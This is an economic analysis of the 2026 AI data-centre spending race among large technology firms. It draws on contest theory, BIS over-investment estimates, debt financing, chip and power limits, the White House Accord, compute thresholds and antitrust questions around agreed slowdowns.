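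According to the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, outside firms increasingly build data centres and lease them to technology companies under long contracts with exit clauses. If a company leaves early, the builder and its lenders bear part of the loss, so the spending is less sunk for the company than for the economy as a whole.

One company is also unlikely to win everything. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud business grew by 39%, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. Microsoft's grew by 48%, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. A contest with several prizes fits better, but more prizes do not necessarily reduce competition. If five equally strong companies compete for three positions worth 100 each, and the highest spenders win, Siegel's result gives each company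 an expected profit of zero, so total spending averages 300. The companies could stop competing only if there were a position for each of them.

Nobody knows how much those positions are worth. When Meta raised its planned spending for 2026 to as much as $145 billion, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that it had no "very precise plan" for how each AI product would develop. An equilibrium can still exist, because a company that cares only about average profit treats a one-in-ten chance of 1,000 like a certain 100, and the truncation argument works as long as the prize's average value is finite. But shared optimism is expensive. If two equal companies believe that a prize of 100 is worth 200, together they spend 200 on average and lose 100.

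Rivals can see some of one another's spending, so in this respect the AI build-out is closer to the dollar auction than to a sealed-bid contest. The large listed companies report their spending every quarter and announce their plans. For 2026, LaC News24 lists about $220 billion for Amazon, $200 billion for Alphabet, $175 billion for Microsoft and $150 billion for Meta. In April, all four published their results within two minutes of one another, and Meta and Alphabet each added $10 billion to their budgets.

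Published spending totals don't show how much computing power goes into training new models, and the BIS says the terms of many private deals are poorly disclosed. These gaps matter because, in a dollar auction with fixed bid increments, a larger budget decides the outcome only if both bidders know who has it. Companies also sign contracts long before the spending appears in their accounts, so a rival may learn of a bid too late to be deterred by it.

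*Price of Thinking* describes the AI compute build-out as a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is each company's best choice whatever the others do. This is a stronger claim than the theory of all-pay contests supports, because a company does best to stay out when a rival has irrevocably committed more than the prize is worth to that company.

### The BIS estimate of over-investment

*The AI investment race*, by the BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, models companies that commit capital to win a few dominant positions. Each company counts business taken from rivals as a gain, although for the industry it is only a transfer. The companies therefore invest more than the technology's benefits to society justify.

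Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the model to company accounts and disclosed deals to estimate how far investment exceeds the efficient level. In the calibrated model, investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level in a baseline that the paper calls conservative, and about 3 times when demand is less elastic, meaning that a fall in price increases use by less.

A much simpler contest shows why the elasticity of demand matters. Suppose five companies share the industry's revenue in proportion to their investment, and each unit of investment provides one unit of computing power. If a 1% fall in price raises the quantity sold by about 2%, the elasticity is 2 and revenue is proportional to the square root of total investment K, say 20√K.

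1. Acting together, the companies would invest 100, take in 200 and make a profit of 100.
2. Acting separately, each ignores most of the damage that its extra capacity does to the price, because four-fifths of the damage falls on the others.
3. In equilibrium they invest 324 in total, take in 360 and make a profit of 36.

With n companies and an elasticity of ε above 1, the ratio of equilibrium investment to the level that maximises joint profit is

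[(1 − 1/(nε))/(1 − 1/ε)]^ε.

For five companies, this gives 2.6 when the elasticity of demand is 4, 3.2 when it is 2, and 6.0 when it is 1.25. When demand is less elastic, new capacity adds less to total revenue, so a larger share of the investing company's added revenue comes from its rivals.

The choice of benchmark matters even more. If customers' gains from the lower price also count, the efficient investment in this example is 400, and the companies invest too little. A finding of over-investment therefore depends on how much of the spending creates capacity that customers value and how much only helps decide who leads. The ratios in the example are not estimates for the AI industry, and the BIS model is far more detailed, with debt, timing and links between companies.

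If annual spending were $740 billion, about $247 billion of it would be excessive at a ratio of 1.5, and about $493 billion at a ratio of 3. But both ratios come from a model that assumes the build-out is a contest, so they aren't evidence that it is one. In a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*, Rungcharoenkitkul makes the warning conditional on contest motives shaping investment this time, and says that demand for AI services could justify a substantial expansion.

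Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, explain the same surge in spending differently, using a model with rare productivity booms. They choose the size of the boom to match the rise in investment projected through 2027. High spending could therefore reflect a contest, an expected boom or both, and spending totals alone cannot show which.

The BIS annual report uses a contest model to calculate the industry's surplus, defined as revenue minus capital spending and debt service, for total commitments of roughly $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. The surplus shrinks as commitments grow, and it can turn negative if productivity falls by half and some of the financing unwinds. Even then, the companies could have expected a profit when they invested.

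In the BIS model, one AI company's failure can also spread to others because the companies own shares in one another and depend on one another's orders, especially when a few companies account for most of these links. The basic all-pay contest lacks this spillover, so one bidder's failure benefits the others.

### Cash, debt and circular financing

Until recently, the largest companies could pay for their data centres out of what they earned. Finance.ua gives these figures for the third quarter of 2026, in billions of dollars. Free cash flow is roughly the cash from a company's operations left after capital spending.

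| Company | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.8 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | More than 50 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 18.6 |
| Meta | 35 | −2.1 |

The four spent $207 billion in total, up from $113 billion a year earlier, and planned to spend another $232 billion in the fourth quarter. Amazon's figures imply that it spent about 1.8 times what its operations brought in. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had a combined free cash flow of $36.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025.

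A company's own earnings act as its budget, in the dollar-auction sense, but it can extend that budget by borrowing. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. Alphabet plans to sell a further $85 billion of securities, and Meta plans to sell $95 billion. LaC News24 also reports a Bank of America forecast that the largest data-centre operators will spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, with a cash shortfall of about $163 billion. They would cover about 86% of that spending from their operations and need outside money for the rest.

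Lenders could refuse to finance AI compute spending. Wachter and Wachter warn that the five largest spenders risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in step with their investment. Investors have also begun to react. After third-quarter reports, the big technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value, and Alphabet's shares fell 13%. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, but it doesn't stop a company with large profits from spending.

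The total amount of money available to borrow may limit compute spending more than any one company's credit does. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the global economy*, report that AI firms raised $243 billion through bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, and had about $200 billion in loans from private credit funds. Those bonds made up about 8% of non-financial companies' bond borrowing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*, puts AI at nearly half of investment-grade issuance. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of bond, so they don't show how much of the market AI has absorbed.

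In the long run, the size of the economy limits AI spending. If global AI investment kept growing on trend from $200 billion in 2024, it would exceed world output by the mid-2030s, according to notes from Princeton University. Growth has to slow before then, but that limit is much too distant to help predict spending in 2027.

Circular financing loosens budgets further. In a typical deal, a chipmaker or data-centre owner buys a stake in an AI developer, which promises to buy chips or computing power in return. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. If those products cost $3 billion to make, the chipmaker has given up $3 billion of resources for a stake it values at $10 billion, and the developer has gained $10 billion worth of computing power. This is like the auctioneer in Shubik's game lending Ann the money for her next bid.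 The AI chip sellers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are backing Meta's $95 billion sale, according to Finance.ua.

Such deals make one company's budget depend on what others decide. Debreu's 1952 existence theorem still guarantees an equilibrium in this case if, among other conditions, each player's options change gradually as the others' choices change. That condition would fail if lenders all withdrew at once. An equilibrium might still exist, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

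Debt also shifts some of the risk from shareholders to creditors, because shareholders of a bankrupt company lose only their shares and creditors bear the remaining losses. *The AI investment race* cites a 1986 article by James Brander and Tracy Lewis, who showed that this limited liability can make indebted companies compete more aggressively. Finance therefore sets only a soft budget for AI companies, which grows with a company's ambitions until investors stop believing in the company and it can no longer fund its spending.

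### Chips and electricity

More money does not immediately produce more chips. Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. AI memory is also scarce. Samsung expected the shortage to worsen in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results*.

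The supply of chips puts a hard cap on the industry's total computing power at any given time, but not on its spending, because buyers can bid up the price. Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI companies had invested far more than chip producers, which pushed up the prices of the equipment AI companies need. Meta attributed part of its budget increase in April to more expensive components.

Suppose two companies each spend 25 on the 100 units of computing power for sale. The price is 0.5 per unit, and each company gets 50 units. If both double their spending, the price rises to 1 and each still gets 50 units. A company's share of the computing power always equals its share of the spending. If its chance of winning also equals its share of the computing power, the companies are in a lottery contest, which has an equilibrium without any cap on spending. For a prize of 100, each company spends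 25 in equilibrium. Doubling the supply of computing power would halve the price and leave their spending unchanged.

The chip shortage is only a soft cap for a single company, which can get more chips by paying more. Those extra chips come at its rivals' expense, at least until manufacturers build more factories. Shortages can even increase investment. The BIS warns that companies may sign long contracts to secure future capacity, which would leave them more exposed if demand is lower than expected.

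Electricity imposes a similar but more local limit. The BIS lists electricity and grid equipment among the bottlenecks in the build-out. The largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026 was Colossus 2, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. A site's grid connection limits how many chips it can run until the connection is enlarged. A company can get around this limit by building elsewhere or generating its own electricity, but both take time and money.

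Physical limits may slow the race for computing power without stopping companies from spending more on it. SpaceX, which runs the Colossus sites, plans to invest $278 billion in 2027, more than three times its $88.1 billion for 2026, according to Finance.ua. If chips and electricity remain scarce, some of that increase will only raise prices.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, the agreement commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the four largest spenders, did not sign it.

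The Accord sets no cap or budget, so each lab in Gan's three-lab model can still choose how much of its computing power goes to capability research, and speeding up remains just as rewarding. The audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more for safety. Gan tests a strong version, in which every lab must devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%. The labs respond by putting the remaining 75% into capability research, up from 50%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, whereas combining the same safety requirement with a common limit on research would reduce it to about 4%.

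A voluntary promise to go slower would not be enough, because at the pace that is best for the labs jointly, each would gain by speeding up. A binding rule could help even if it allowed only a modest delay. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 47% with a common research share that delays the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months.

Even this rule would not cap spending on computing power. In Gan's model, each lab's supply of chips keeps growing regardless of the rule, so a slower lab has more of them when it reaches each stage. The rule would strictly cap research if inspectors could tell research from other uses, but labs could evade the cap if they could disguise research as work for customers.

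### Compute caps and legal thresholds

Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes capping the computation used to train any one model at 10²⁷ operations, with a separate limit on how fast a system may run. If governments enforced it, the training limit would be a hard cap on the computation in each training run, but not on total spending. Companies at the limit could still buy chips to serve more customers, run more experiments or train several smaller models. They would also have more reason to compete on data and algorithms.

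The effect of tighter limits on safety is also uncertain, as shown by the model in which firms divide a scarce resource between speed and safety. Wioletta Dziuda, who co-developed the model, suggested to UChicago News that governments could instead limit the number of competitors and support those that remain.

Some existing laws impose duties on AI developers when the computation used to train a model exceeds a threshold. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

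A threshold like this is at most a weak cap on spending. Crossing it brings extra costs, but these needn't be much higher for a developer that goes far beyond it than for one that goes slightly beyond it. If compliance costs 1, a developer that would gain 0.5 by crossing the threshold stays below it, and one that would gain 50 crosses it. The largest developers have the most to gain, so the threshold restrains them least.

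US export controls only partly limit one side of the race. They ban sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but LaC News24 notes that those companies can still use such chips remotely. In a sealed contest, a hard limit on only one bidder lets the other win by spending slightly more than that limit. Remote access weakens this advantage because the restricted side can rent the chips it is barred from buying.

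### Antitrust law

AI companies could try to agree on a spending cap themselves. In a first-price all-pay auction for a prize of 100, two equal bidders expect no profit without a cap. If they agree to spend no more than 40, each spends 40 and expects a profit of 10. They benefit because the agreement reduces competition, which antitrust law exists to prevent. A slowdown that the companies want for safety reasons could also raise their profits, and a court might find it hard to tell whether safety or profit was the motive.

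*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September 2026. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development. Whatever the courts decide, the suit makes an agreed limit riskier to propose. If rivals could not lawfully enforce such a limit, a company that broke it would have little to fear from them.

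Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it safer for companies to discuss a spending limit, but it would not bind a company that preferred to keep spending. A cap imposed by law would avoid both problems, because companies would not have to agree to it and could not simply withdraw.
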